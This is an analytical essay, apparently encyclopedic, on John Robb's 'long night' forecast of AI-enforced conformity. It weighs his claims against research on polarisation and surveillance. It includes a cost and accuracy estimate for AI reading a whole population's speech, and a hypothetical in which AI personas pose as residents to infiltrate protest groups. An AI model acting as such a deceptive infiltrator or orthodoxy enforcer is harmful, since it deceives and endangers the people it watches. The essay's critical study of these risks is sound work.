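# John Robb's "long night": his forecast of conformity enforced by networks and AI

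## What does John Robb mean by "the long night"?

"The long night" is John Robb's name for a lasting political order in which digital networks and artificial intelligence (AI) enforce one set of beliefs and shut dissenters out of ordinary life. Robb, an American analyst of war and technology, has used the phrase since the late 2010s. The order he describes is stable, although the name can suggest a long period of chaos. He also writes at length about hostile online tribes, vanishing trust, and governments that few people consider legitimate, but he treats this chaos as what leads to the long night. His broader term for rule through control of digital networks is "networked tyranny", and the long night is networked tyranny that has become entrenched and that nobody can remove.

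In *The Long Night Returns*, a newsletter post of 17 December 2025, Robb defined the long night as "a sameness of thought and approach" that an all-pervading, AI-powered surveillance network imposes on everyone. The network's champions are a politically dominant establishment of believers who find and reinforce one another online. They use it to narrow public thought to a single orthodoxy that people suffer for contradicting.

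### From insurgents to rulers

Robb came to the subject through guerrilla warfare. He graduated from the US Air Force Academy and flew special operations missions with Delta Force and SEAL Team 6. He then took a master's degree at Yale and in the mid-1990s became one of the first internet analysts, at the research firm Forrester. He later co-founded Gomez, a performance-measurement company, and ran UserLand, a small software firm that did much to popularise blogging. He told the podcast The Great Simplification that he started his blog, Global Guerrillas, in 2003 to describe a war in Iraq that did not match the news. His book *Brave New War* came out in 2007, and the blog continues as a newsletter under the same name.

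Robb's early work explained how small groups could beat a superpower. He counted about 70 factions in Iraq that would have fought one another if left alone, but that cooperated to expel American forces and freely copied each other's successful attacks. He called this open source insurgency, after the way volunteers build software together. Its main weapon was systems disruption, which means hitting a few critical points in an oil or power network so that failures cascade through the rest. In a 2010 interview with Boing Boing, he cited MEND, a loose movement of militants in the Niger Delta that took a million barrels a day of Nigerian oil production off the market in 2007. He also credited MEND with helping to set off the financial panic of 2008, through its effect on oil prices and American mortgage defaults, which seems to overstate the influence of one militia.

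Specialists disagreed about the book's ideas. Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine, thought it an important contribution in his Small Wars Journal review, *Global Guerrillas* (2007). Readers who argued in the comments in 2011 were less enthusiastic, and one objected that "open source warfare" covered so many different conflicts that it explained none of them.

Nothing in this early work obviously points towards a tyranny. In 2010 Robb expected the opposite. He thought large-scale government was on its way out and that militias, gangs and self-sufficient towns would fill the gap. Voices of VR's *Networked Tribalism* traces how his attention moved as the networks changed, from the Iraqi insurgency to protest movements such as Occupy Wall Street, then to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and finally to networked tribalism, his term for large online groups united by opposition to a common enemy.

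By 2019 Robb saw two sorts of network at work in American politics. In The Jim Rutt Show's *John Robb on Asymmetric & Networked Conflict & Strategy*, he described the one that elected Trump as a disruptive insurgency of the kind he already knew. The other, formed by its opponents, converged on shared values and then enforced them, pressing companies, officials and the media to conform and to remove people who would not. Such a movement gains by running networks, so it has no reason to break them. Robb's premise was still that people and states depend on networks they do not control, which means a ruler can cut off a person much as a guerrilla cuts a country off from its oil.

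### The phrase since 2017

In *The Pursuit of Chaos* (2025), Robb dates the name to 2017, when the online coalition behind the American left, which he calls the "Blue Network", formed to oppose Trump. He thought its way of making decisions was flawed and would drive it to seek ever more centralisation and control. He feared that, with AI close at hand, it could go too far and push the country into stasis.

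The phrase was in use by 4 January 2019, when the blog Exopermaculture reposted a note from Robb as *The Long Night Is Coming* (2019). In it, Robb wrote of a "long night of networked tyranny" and said he had spent a good part of the previous year writing about its arrival. Most of the note, though, is an essay by an anonymous friend, who forecast a year of bitter conflict over impeachment and the coming election and warned Americans that their neighbours would become a graver threat to them than the federal government. The friend's forecast doesn't describe the long night as Robb defines it, but readers who met the phrase there could easily have thought it referred to that conflict.

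Robb described the idea much more fully in two interviews in 2021, after the big platforms had banned Trump and cut off the social network Parler. Speaking to Kennelly in *The Dark Side of the Global Village*, he warned of a "Long Night of automated repression" ruled by networked corporations, which would seek legitimacy by allying with activists on the left. In October he told the security consultant Matt Devost, in OODA Loop's *John Robb on Hyper-networked Tribes, Digital Sovereignty, Digital Identity, Digital Rights*, that many in Congress wanted to take control of Facebook and Google more than to reform them. By then he pictured government and corporations more as partners.

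The outcome is much the same in all these versions, a single orthodoxy with no room for dissent and no way out, but the enforcers have changed. In April 2025 Robb listed them as global technology companies, AIs and hundreds of millions of online adherents. By December he described the surveillance network as the enforcer and the believers as its sponsors. A couple of months later, on the podcast Trust Revolution, he called the long night a modern totalitarian surveillance state and said a very small group of people with the right network access could run it.

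Robb's forecast now gives crowds a smaller role and machines a larger one. AI was already part of it in 2021, when he imagined AIs that could follow the conversations of a billion people in real time and act on them. In December 2025 he revised the timing, saying that AI was now good enough to do this, or soon would be.

### How the order would work

Robb told OODA Loop that the orthodoxy would extend beyond political speech to govern what people may think, do and buy, at work and at home as well as online. In his example, a government declares a continuous climate emergency and sets out to reduce consumption, and anyone who wants to drive a little more or use extra electricity becomes a dissenter. In 2021 Robb expected the approved beliefs to come from the left, and in December 2025 he still named the Blue Network as the likely builder of such a system in the United States, though nothing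 in the mechanism he describes requires the beliefs to come from the left.

Constant monitoring makes such detailed rules enforceable, and Robb argues that most of the system for it already exists. Over twenty years, companies that wanted to sell advertising and keep users engaged learned to collect data on whole populations, interpret it and act on it. He calls the result "a surveillance state in a box". A government that wants one could take it over or make a deal with its owners instead of building its own.

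The punishment is disconnection, which means cutting a person off from platforms, payments, work or services. Robb told Devost that there would be no gulags in the traditional sense, and that disconnection in a modern society amounts to "economic and social suicide".

A hypothetical self-employed bookkeeper who breaks the orthodoxy badly enough to be worth punishing would be punished without a court conviction. Her accounting software would stop accepting her password, so she could not open her clients' files. Her payment processor would close her account, so clients who wanted to stay could not easily pay her. If she applied for a salaried job, the employer would find that the system rated her unsuitable. Robb's December 2025 list of penalties includes this rating and limits on public services. Robb estimates that her income would fall to nothing.

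Her social life shrinks to the people she can meet in person, and even meeting them is harder than it sounds. Devost said he coached a school hockey team whose families kept in touch through a Facebook page. If he had been locked out of Facebook, he would have lost his main means of coaching. Robb added that bystanders tend to assume the person deserved it, and he asked whether the penalty fits the offence and what happens to somebody who never learns the reason. He described the result to Kennelly as an open-air prison.

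Today different companies control access to different services, and a person who loses Facebook normally keeps a bank account. The damage becomes total only if the companies all act together, so the scheme can't do much to individuals until companies comply. Robb took the bans of early 2021 as proof that they could act together, arguing that if they can remove a sitting president, they can remove anybody. But that president won back the White House in 2024. Robb credits Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter for the reprieve. If he is right, one sale was enough to undo the most famous disconnection so far.

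Robb thinks a mature system would not leave that sort of opening, because the controls would be part of the infrastructure through which people talk, work and trade. He argued on Trust Revolution that people would have to discuss changing the system before they could change it, and that is the kind of talk the system is meant to stop. Past some point, reform would fail before anyone had properly proposed it. At least from within, Robb's order has no weak point as obvious as a dictator, who can die or lose a war.

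Robb expects this conformity to cause stagnation. New ideas are disruptive, so a system built to suppress disruption also suppresses the ideas a society needs to solve its problems. Robb compares the result to a feudal dark age. In his telling, feudal farmers built up no wealth and created no broad markets because only aristocrats could own the land they worked, and growth came once ordinary families held property. The history is rough, but the comparison conveys the effect on society, a long time in which little improves. He compares the surveillance itself to the work of the Stasi, the East German secret police. He expects the system to break down eventually, as its beliefs drift too far from reality. In 2019 he described the same worry as a spectrum, with China at one end, risking stagnation through total agreement, and Russia at the other, corrupt from too much disruption. He thought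 the best place to be was on the edge between them.

### China and "network fascism"

China is Robb's closest example of the long night in practice. He told OODA Loop that Xi Jinping saw early what Chinese technology companies had built and took control of it for the state. Robb was also struck by how far China's pressure reached abroad. He said Hollywood studios avoid any film that shows China in a bad light, even one they would never release there, because Beijing would punish the whole studio. Devost gave an example from inside the country. After a global retailer fell out with the authorities, customers could no longer use a ride-hailing app to get to its shops, because the shops had vanished from the data.

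In the 2021 interview, Robb called this arrangement "network fascism". He defines classic fascism as dictatorial capitalism: private companies still organised much of the economy and competed a little, but the state made them all work in the same direction. That took enormous amounts of propaganda and worked only up to a point. Networks make this alignment far easier. In China, the government sets the direction and uses its network controls to turn companies, organisations and individuals towards it. In an American version, he suspected, corporations would help to choose the direction. This thin definition of fascism omits the violence, nationalism and cult of the leader that historians usually stress. It is best read as a claim about how states and companies might work together.

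In a June 2026 post on *Global Guerrillas*, Robb argued that networked tyranny is the last resort of "hollow states", countries that have lost the national loyalty that once held them together. He named China as an exception to this hollowing. China may therefore show what networked tyranny looks like, but it developed it differently and so doesn't support his account of how Western countries would come to adopt it.

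In 2019, Robb singled out China's social credit system as the way the country could enforce total agreement. Many in the West saw it similarly, including Mike Pence, then US vice president, who in 2018 called it Orwellian and said it aimed to control virtually every facet of human life. Researchers who have studied it closely describe something much patchier. According to SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, China has several separate systems: blacklists for serious legal violations, a government-run financial credit register, commercial credit scores from technology firms, and city schemes that reward and punish behaviour. Only the city schemes much resemble what Robb has in mind, and just 19 of roughly 330 cities had one.

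The patchiness has several causes. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) compared how cities score individuals and found that city governments play the pivotal role and are themselves evaluated. *Trust is good, control is better*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, attributes the varied results to tension between Beijing and local governments and to bureaucracies with competing interests. According to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, nobody ever intended full integration, and the various schemes share little beyond the aim of making people and firms obey laws and regulations. That aim is much narrower than imposing a single orthodoxy of thought. The Wire China's *The Grand Experiment* (2023) described the system as "more dysfunctional than dystopian".

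Social credit is a poor model for the long night, but it is only part of how the Chinese state watches people, and probably not the most intrusive part. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the German research institute MERICS, expected the authorities to integrate their digital monitoring further, and noted that more invasive domestic security platforms had advanced rapidly with far fewer limits. Robb would have a stronger case if he based it on those platforms. He might also reply that AI will replace the bureaucrats who made social credit such a muddle, since he told Trust Revolution that the long night needs no buildings full of them. But the main trouble in China was that agencies and cities wanted different things, and automating each of them separately would not make them agree.

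## How does he think societies get there, and what would trigger it?

Robb begins with nationalism, which he considers useful because a shared loyalty lets strangers trust each other and gives a government a single direction. In his June 2026 post *Hollow State End Game*, he argued that most countries threw this loyalty away and that globalisation was a major cause. In his account, citizens then attached themselves to a race, a religion or a foreign state, and such attachments form quickly online. The new groups compete, distrust spreads, and government becomes incoherent and corrupt. Eventually the state loses all legitimacy and resorts to networked tyranny.

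Robb wrote about hollow states long before he made the rest of this argument. Technoccult's *Renegade Futurist Roundtable* (2009) reproduced a definition in which the hollow state keeps its leaders, laws and bureaucracy but lacks the "legitimacy, services, and control" of a real nation-state. A year later, Polizeros' *the decline of the west* (2010) reported his view that the global economic system would reduce nation-states to shells. The hollow state simply withered in that earlier version, but in the 2026 version it fights to survive, and that change connects it to the long night.

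Robb described the corruption in *The Sack of America*, in January 2026. He started with benefit fraud in Minnesota, where federal prosecutors had identified more than $1 billion, then added cybercrime, the 2008 crash and the move of American factories abroad. He put fraud against the federal government at $550 billion to $750 billion a year, citing insiders at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. The GAO's own estimate, published in 2024, was $233 billion to $521 billion. That is still enormous, but it uses data from 2018 to 2022, which includes the pandemic, when agencies paid out money fast with few checks. That haste probably explains some of the fraud better than a loss of national loyalty does.

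Timing is a bigger problem for the theory. In surveys compiled by the Pew Research Center, 77% of Americans trusted the federal government most of the time in 1964, but only about a quarter did by 1980. Most of the fall came during the years of Vietnam, Watergate and high inflation, before the trade deals Robb blames and long before social networks. Trust then recovered in the late 1990s, when globalisation was well under way. It has since fallen to around a fifth or below, so the later part of Robb's account may still fit the data.

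### Networked tribalism

Robb has worked out the online tribes more fully than any other part of the chain. He says they begin as a way to cope with having too much to read. He told Voices of VR in 2020 that people used to read a book or a report, form an opinion and then argue about it within accepted limits. Nobody can do that with a feed that never stops, so people pick out the items that fit a pattern they already know, and the members of a tribe maintain the pattern together. In *Tribal Terrorism* (April 2026), Robb called this the first, early solution to information overload.

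His best example is from October 2020, when Trump caught COVID and the official accounts contradicted one another. Some people on the left concluded that he had hidden his illness and was spreading it, while some on the right suspected an assassination attempt. Corrections do little good once a pattern has taken hold. Robb said when he pointed out errors, people answered that the same thing was happening everywhere anyway. Asking how the mistake arose would have meant questioning the pattern and, with it, their membership in the tribe.

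An ordinary tribe has a story about what its members have overcome together. Robb thinks vast online groups can't agree on anything so positive. Two anti-racists may define justice differently, he said, but they can agree that a particular act is racist, so the group organises itself around what it hates. Video strengthens the bond through what he calls empathic triggers. People who watched the video of George Floyd's killing felt it as if it were happening to them, but they felt no such sympathy for anyone they placed on the other side.

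Robb built this on the work of David Ronfeldt, a researcher at the RAND Corporation. In *Tribes, Institutions, Markets, Networks* (1996), Ronfeldt described four ways societies organise themselves: kinship groups, hierarchies such as armies and states, markets, and collaborative networks. He expected the information revolution to strengthen networks. In *In Search of How Societies Work* (2007), he added that the tribe was the first form to mature and still gives people identity and belonging, in everything from nationalism to fan clubs. He later decided that tribes and networks are closely related. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *David Ronfeldt on the Differences Between Tribes and Networks*, he noted that both work mainly sideways, between members, while institutions work from the top down and markets from the bottom up.

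In Ronfeldt's terms, a hollow state has institutions and markets but has lost the tribal layer that held them together. His scheme gives a reason to expect some sort of tribe to replace that layer. Robb adds the claims that the replacements must depend on hatred and that one of them will crush the rest.

The Blue Network's main rival is the Red Network, Robb's name for the online coalition behind the American right. It keeps changing the subject before its opponents can respond, and Trump is its "plausible promise", the one thing a quarrelsome crowd can agree to support. The Blue Network relies on shaming, which makes people afraid of being cast out. In 2020 Robb thought the left had become more tribal than the right because it saw Trump as a threat to its existence, and he expected the right to become just as aggressive.

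Some evidence supports him on this. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Trump's supporters tracked down people who had made light of the death and pressed their employers to discipline them. Reuters counted more than 600 Americans who lost their jobs or were suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined over their remarks.

Robb goes further and blames networked tribalism for Kirk's murder and the attempts on Trump's life. He claims that every attacker's manifesto is full of tribal patterns. But Thomas Crooks, who shot at Trump in Pennsylvania in July 2024, left no known manifesto, and the FBI found no clear motive.

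### Do social networks make people hate each other?

Researchers have tested this by changing what people see online and then measuring affective polarisation (dislike of the other party and its supporters). The largest tests took place around the 2020 American election, in cooperation with Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. The study had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. After three months, polarisation had not measurably changed.

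Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of their 23,377 participants. They too found no change in attitudes, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is small. Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid people to leave the platforms for six weeks and found effects close to zero on polarisation and on the perceived legitimacy of the election. The legitimacy result bears directly on Robb's causal chain, which requires online conflict to reduce the state's legitimacy.

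One weakness of the feed experiment is that Meta was changing its ordinary feed at the time. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that emergency measures around the election had reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in that feed. The comparison group may therefore have had a calmer Facebook than usual.

A smaller experiment on X came closer to the mechanism Robb describes. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 campaign and had them install a browser extension. A language model picked out posts that expressed hatred of the other party or hostility to democracy, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree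 scale, and people who saw more felt about two degrees colder. The researchers compared a two-degree shift to about three years of change in the American population.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions on several issues to the right, and they kept following the conservative activists they had discovered even after switching it off. The algorithm did not significantly affect how much they disliked the other party.

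Posts that attack an enemy seem to increase hostility, as Robb would expect, but the effect is modest, and taking away the algorithm or the whole platform for a few weeks does not remove the hostility. He could fairly object that such experiments change one person's feed and leave the rest of society as it was. Comparisons between countries avoid that problem, but they give him little support. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2022), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, followed twelve rich democracies over four decades. Polarisation rose most steeply in the United States but fell in six of the twelve countries, including Britain, although people in all of them went online. Something particular to America probably explains much of the rise there.

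### COVID, Trump and the sale of Twitter

Robb treats the pandemic as the first trigger. He said on The Great Simplification that states, companies and network tribes resort to coercion when their decisions go badly and persuasion has failed, citing the COVID response as an example. Mark Zuckerberg gave this view some support in 2024, when he wrote to Congress that the Biden administration had pressed Meta for months to remove some COVID posts. That same year, the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over such pressure because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether it was legal.

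By August 2022 Robb thought a more permanent emergency had begun. In *The Perma-War*, Robb (2022) argued that America had stumbled into a war on "anti-democratic forces" that included Russia, China and Trump's supporters at home. Declaring war on a problem, as earlier governments had done with drugs and terrorism, justifies extreme measures and turns critics into traitors. This time, he wrote, a "networked swarm" had started the war and the government had followed. But emergencies also end, as the American public health emergency did in May 2023, and voters returned the supposed domestic enemy to power eighteen months later. The war on terrorism supports Robb's case better, since some of its surveillance powers have outlasted the panic by two decades.

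The second trigger came in January 2021, when the big platforms removed Trump after his supporters stormed the Capitol. Twitter cited the risk of further incitement to violence. Robb believes the pandemic and this ban together made the long night look inevitable, until Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and delayed it.

Robb may give Musk's purchase of Twitter too much credit. Musk restored Trump's account within a month, but Meta and YouTube restored theirs in early 2023 without a change of owner. Trump had also started his own network, and he didn't post on Twitter again until August 2023. The ban was already weakening for reasons that had little to do with Musk, including the awkwardness of excluding a leading candidate for president. Robb admitted on The Great Simplification that it was nerve-racking to see so much depend on "one relatively unstable guy".

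### The speech laws in Britain and the European Union

Robb thinks the long night has been delayed in America but is advancing in Europe through laws and officials. He says Britain arrests 30 people a day for "offensive speech". His figure is close to one that *The Times* published in April 2025, based on custody records. In 2023, 37 police forces made 12,183 arrests under two communications laws, or about 33 a day.

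Those laws cover "grossly offensive" messages, a term vague enough to worry civil libertarians. They also cover threats and obscene messages, and they apply to letters and phone calls. Police say some of the arrests come from serious domestic abuse cases. Nobody has published a breakdown, so the number of people arrested for an opinion is unknown. Courts sentenced roughly 1,100 people for these offences that year, which suggests that most arrests did not end in a sentence, though an arrest alone can frighten people into silence.

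Defenders of the British laws argue that a threat is no less frightening when it comes by phone, and that the state has a duty to stop people from organising violence online. They often cite the riots of summer 2024, when some people online urged crowds to burn hotels housing asylum seekers.

Robb thinks the state's real motive is to hide its own failures. His example is a viral video from Dundee of a 12-year-old girl brandishing axes. According to Robb, the authorities charged her and suppressed coverage, and a court later convicted the man who filmed her, along with his sister, of assaulting the girls. But Scottish law restricts reports that identify children in criminal cases, and contempt rules limit what newspapers can print before any trial, so coverage would be thin even if nobody were protecting the government.

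The European Union's fine on X is easier to check. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, about $140 million, under the Digital Services Act. It found that X's blue tick deceived users because anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers seeking access to public data. None of these findings concerned a post that X refused to delete.

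Robb sees the fine as a way to force X to open up its data, so that the EU can prove further violations and impose more fines. The suspicion isn't absurd, since one of the three grounds for the fine involves data and the Commission was separately investigating illegal content on X, but the same data could also clear the company.

Supporters of the act see it as protection against the power of the platforms. A company that deletes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why and allow an appeal, and the user can take the dispute to an outside body. This addresses one of Robb's complaints about disconnection, that the victim may never learn the reason for it. The act protects users less where it requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to "civic discourse" and elections, because a cautious company could meet such a vague duty by removing too much.

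### The forecast for 2026 to 2029

Robb's December 2025 forecast starts with the Republican Party breaking into factions. In it, the party does badly in the 2026 midterms and worse in 2028, when it no longer has Trump to unite it. The Blue Network treats its victory as a mandate to regain control of online information. From 2029 regulators put pressure on X, Tesla and SpaceX, which lowers the valuations that Musk relies on to fund his plans. He steps away from X, and its next owner complies.

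The midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first date on this calendar, but they are a poor test of Robb's forecast. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since the Second World War, so Republican losses would have been normal even without any networks. Only Republican gains would have been strong evidence against the forecast.

The later steps are more doubtful. The Democrats must win, make X a priority and get past the courts, Musk must give in, and the new owner must obey. If each of these five steps had an independent 70% chance, the whole sequence would have about a 17% chance. The courts look like a serious obstacle because in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not use regulatory threats against private companies to suppress speech they dislike. Robb's scenario also assumed that Musk could give up X and keep the rest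 of his business. In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, the company that owned X, which makes X harder to separate and ties it to a firm the government needs for launching rockets.

Robb's own reporting also raises doubts about the strength of the Blue Network. In February 2026 he described how activists in Minneapolis tried to turn outrage at immigration raids into a national movement on the scale of 2020. The activists had training manuals and alert systems, and federal agents had shot two people, but Robb concluded that the wider protest had failed to develop.

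### A winning network or a frightened state

Robb describes two routes to the long night and does not clearly separate them. In December 2025, he warned of a network that wins outright and uses government and companies to impose its beliefs. In June 2026, he warned of a weak state that clings to power because nobody believes in it any more. He had also described something like the second route on The Great Simplification, where he expected the system to become more domineering as physical resources run short.

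The two causes would produce different patterns of control. If a winning network is the cause, controls should follow a decisive election, enforce the victors' beliefs, spare their friends, and change direction when the other side wins. If a frightened state is the cause, controls should tighten as governments become less popular, whichever party is in office, and should fall mainly on news that embarrasses the state. Britain looks more like the second case, since a Conservative government passed the Online Safety Act in 2023 and a Labour government has enforced it. The punishments after Kirk's death look more like the first, except that the Red Network was in power.

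Robb is also inconsistent about whether the second route is inevitable. On 17 June 2026 he wrote that networked tyranny was the only thing a hollow state could do. Thirteen days later, in *Locking Down Autonomy*, he wrote that hollow states were starting to act like nations again to avoid decline and chaos, which contradicts the earlier claim if both refer to the same countries.

A deeper difficulty with the second route is that a state too incoherent to govern might also be too incoherent to run a system of total control. Robb's 2009 definition listed control among the things a hollow state lacks. He came close to an answer in *The Disruption Doctrine* (1 March 2026). After popular uprisings toppled several weak governments near Russia between 2003 and 2005, he wrote, others learned to restrict the internet, crack down on independent organisations and raise loyal militias, building an "armored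 core". A government can evidently fail at most things and still be good at repression, since Iran's rulers survived the protests of 2009 and those of Belarus survived the protests of 2020.

Those governments secured their own survival, though, and many Iranians and Belarusians still disagreed with them in private. The long night requires an orthodoxy, which somebody has to define and keep revising as events change. In a state full of rival tribes, the tribes would fight over who does this. Automation wouldn't settle which tribe gives the orders, just as it wouldn't make China's agencies agree. Companies could define the orthodoxy instead, and Robb told The Great Simplification that corporations would hold most of the levers. A more likely path may combine his two routes, with an unpopular government building the powers out of fear and a network inheriting them when it later wins an election.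 The network would then have to use those powers to shut out its rivals before it lost the next election.

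## What part does AI play?

In Robb's forecast, AI does the work of a secret police force. He told OODA Loop in 2021 that companies had built a surveillance state "in a box". He added that companies held most of the data and did most AI development, and that more data made for better AI. He now calls the finished product "surveillance-state-as-a-service", after the software that businesses rent instead of building. It means AI that censors, profiles and scores a whole population with few human staff.

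Robb expects this service to grow in three stages, starting with censorship. AI analyses every conversation and image that any device captures, on every platform, and soon does so in real time. In the second stage, the builders train AI systems to hold orthodox views and to discourage, disparage or block any conversation that strays from them. Robb estimates that about a billion people use AI as a friend, colleague, therapist, adviser or tutor. He is particularly worried about AI tutors, because they would guide a child's character towards the orthodoxy. In the last stage, every person has an AI "minder" that keeps a detailed profile of them, predicts their behaviour, scores them for threat and deviation, and punishes infractions, if necessary by disconnecting them.

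### The Stasi without the staff

Robb's point of comparison is the Stasi, which watched East Germans more closely than almost any other secret police has watched a population. The archivist Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, says it had 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people. The Soviet KGB had one for every 595. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the Stasi also had 189,000 informers in 1989, based on a historian's study that replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000. A force on the same scale in the United States, with about 340 million people, would need 1.9 million employees and 3.9 million informers.

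The comparison slightly overstates the Stasi's surveillance capacity, since its staff also guarded politicians, checked passports and traded in weapons. Even with all those people, it could listen to very little. *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a book from the German federal archive (Bundesarchiv), puts the limit in the late 1980s at 4,000 simultaneous phone calls and adds that the Stasi had far too few staff to evaluate what it could record. An internal Stasi thesis claimed that one employee could read about 800 letters a day, which the book treats as hardly believable.

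The Stasi therefore had to choose whom to watch. Its agents tapped particular people or numbers, usually at another department's request. AI could make it possible to monitor everyone first and choose the targets afterwards. Robb is right to stress this change.

Informers are harder for AI to replace, because it can analyse only what a device has captured. An informer could report on a conversation in a kitchen with no telephone. Most kitchens now have a phone with a microphone in them, but somebody still has to switch the microphone on and collect the sound. Reading encrypted messages similarly requires access to a phone at one end or membership of the group. The Stasi's knowledge also did not save the East German state. Hundreds of thousands of people protested in the streets in autumn 1989, and the Stasi was gone within four months.

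### The price of reading a whole country

A rough estimate shows how much cheaper AI has made the reading. Suppose a government already has a recording of everything Americans say in a day, and wants a cheap language model to check it for dissent. Models charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. The quantities and prices below are assumptions that are easy to change.

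| Task | Assumptions | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Turning speech into text | 340 million people, 15,000 words each at 150 words a minute; one cent per hour of audio | $5.7 million |
| Reading the text | Four tokens for every three words; 10 cents per million tokens | $680,000 |
| Writing a verdict | 100 tokens per person; 40 cents per million tokens | $14,000 |

The total is about $6.4 million a day, or $2.3 billion a year. Reading alone costs about 73 cents per person per year. If every price were ten times higher, the total would be $23 billion, far less than the $190 billion it would cost to employ 1.9 million Stasi-style workers at $100,000 each. The estimate supports Robb's central point that a shortage of readers no longer protects anyone, but it leaves out recording, storage and enforcement, which could easily cost more than the AI.

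Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than price. Suppose one American in a thousand, or 340,000 people, is a dissenter the system is meant to find. If it found all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everybody else, it would flag about 3.4 million innocent people on the first day, ten for every dissenter. If the mistakes fell at random each day, 97% of innocent people would be flagged at least once within a year.

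Checking the flags by hand, at half an hour per case, would take more than 230,000 people, about two and a half times the Stasi's full-time staff. A better model, at $5 per million tokens, could instead reread every flagged transcript for less than $400,000 a day. If it also had a 1% error rate, and its errors were unrelated to the cheap model's, it would cut the number of innocent people flagged to 34,000. In practice, both models would probably misread the same sarcasm, slang and quotations, so the improvement would be smaller.

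A ruthless government might not care about false alarms. Jedlitschka argues that the myth of an all-seeing Stasi was crucial to East German rule, because uncertainty kept most people obedient. False alarms can add to that uncertainty, but if the system punishes loyal people nearly as often as dissenters, obeying is no longer worthwhile. The long night would need enough accuracy to make conformity worthwhile, which also requires a stable definition of dissent.

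### Is AI good enough to be a minder?

A minder has to follow a person for years, which is harder than reading one day's transcript. In October 2025 Robb doubted that AI could do this soon. He wrote in *An Economic Singularity* that model improvement was slowing despite massive investment, and that attempts to build persistent, coherent AI companions had stalled. The companions were usable for hours but needed to work for months or years. He also thought AI was unlikely to rapidly improve itself in the short to medium term.

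The slowdown did not happen. By June 2026 Robb himself wrote of "rapid improvements" and said the leading systems could do about 16 hours of work without oversight. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Faster progress makes Robb's December forecast more plausible than his October one. An AI that succeeds at 46% of tasks lasting a few hours is still too unreliable to judge someone's life, but an AI minder might not need to work continuously. It could write a summary each evening and resume from it the next morning, much as one Stasi officer could take over another's file. Any mistakes about the person would then carry over too.

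### Who would switch it on?

Robb said on Trust Revolution that starting the system would take only "the political will or the political mistake". *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) reaches almost the same conclusion, that pervasive surveillance depends only on policy and budget priorities. Ball is a journalist who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying service. In Ball's account, the NSA spent billions of dollars, and the only result it could show was the discovery of one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. The agency collected more than it could analyse, Ball writes, but AI removes that limit.

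Robb and Ball fear different governments. Robb expects the Blue Network to build the system after it returns to power. Ball's scenario begins under the present Trump administration, with immigration agents in a Democratic city or federal agents at polling stations. In it, the FBI claims to be looking for foreign interference and runs hundreds of AI personas that spend months posting like local residents. The personas gain entry to the private groups where people organise protests, then collect names, meeting places and careless remarks. Other software matches the usernames to commercial data that federal agencies have bought legally. When the protest starts, facial recognition identifies the organisers for arrest.

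These personas are the automated informers that Robb's account depends on. Encryption doesn't keep them out, because the group's members let them in. Ball's scenario is hypothetical, but he says all the technology for it exists and is widely used. Police already use networks of licence-plate cameras, and Ball links to a 404 Media report that officers used cameras supplied by Flock to track a man across state lines and create a pretext for searching his car for cannabis.

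Local politics has slowed some of this. Denver and other cities are dropping their Flock cameras. But an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *July 2026 Archives* (2026) warns that cities switching to Axon, a rival, may gain little privacy because Axon's cameras also collect far more than plate numbers.

Robb's and Ball's accounts of the Minneapolis protests against immigration raids depend heavily on whom each sees as the villain. Robb saw the work of a trained vanguard trying to provoke the government into overreacting, while Ball saw peaceful protest of a kind that AI surveillance could make impossible. Both could be partly right, and the same surveillance would work against either kind of protest.

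Ball's scenario is also narrower than the long night. His imagined government uses arrests and conspiracy charges to stop particular people from organising, and it doesn't need to control what everyone believes. Self-censorship could lead from one to the other. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) identifies self-censorship as the most urgent long-term danger of AI surveillance, drawing on Jon Penney's book *Chilling Effects*. People who think they are always being watched avoid anything that might look deviant, even if no rule forbids it. The essay quotes Larry Ellison of Oracle, a technology company close to the Trump administration, who expects citizens to be "on their best behavior" because of constant recording.

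Self-censorship would let a government get much of the conformity Robb forecasts without perfect scores or a complete orthodoxy. It would also make a "political mistake" more dangerous. A system that officials build only to catch fraudsters or foreign agents could still frighten people out of ordinary dissent. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that individual rights are surviving for now on "the good fortune of incompetence". If so, the incompetence of Robb's hollow states has protected their citizens, and AI could end that protection without making the states more legitimate.

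### Two meanings of alignment

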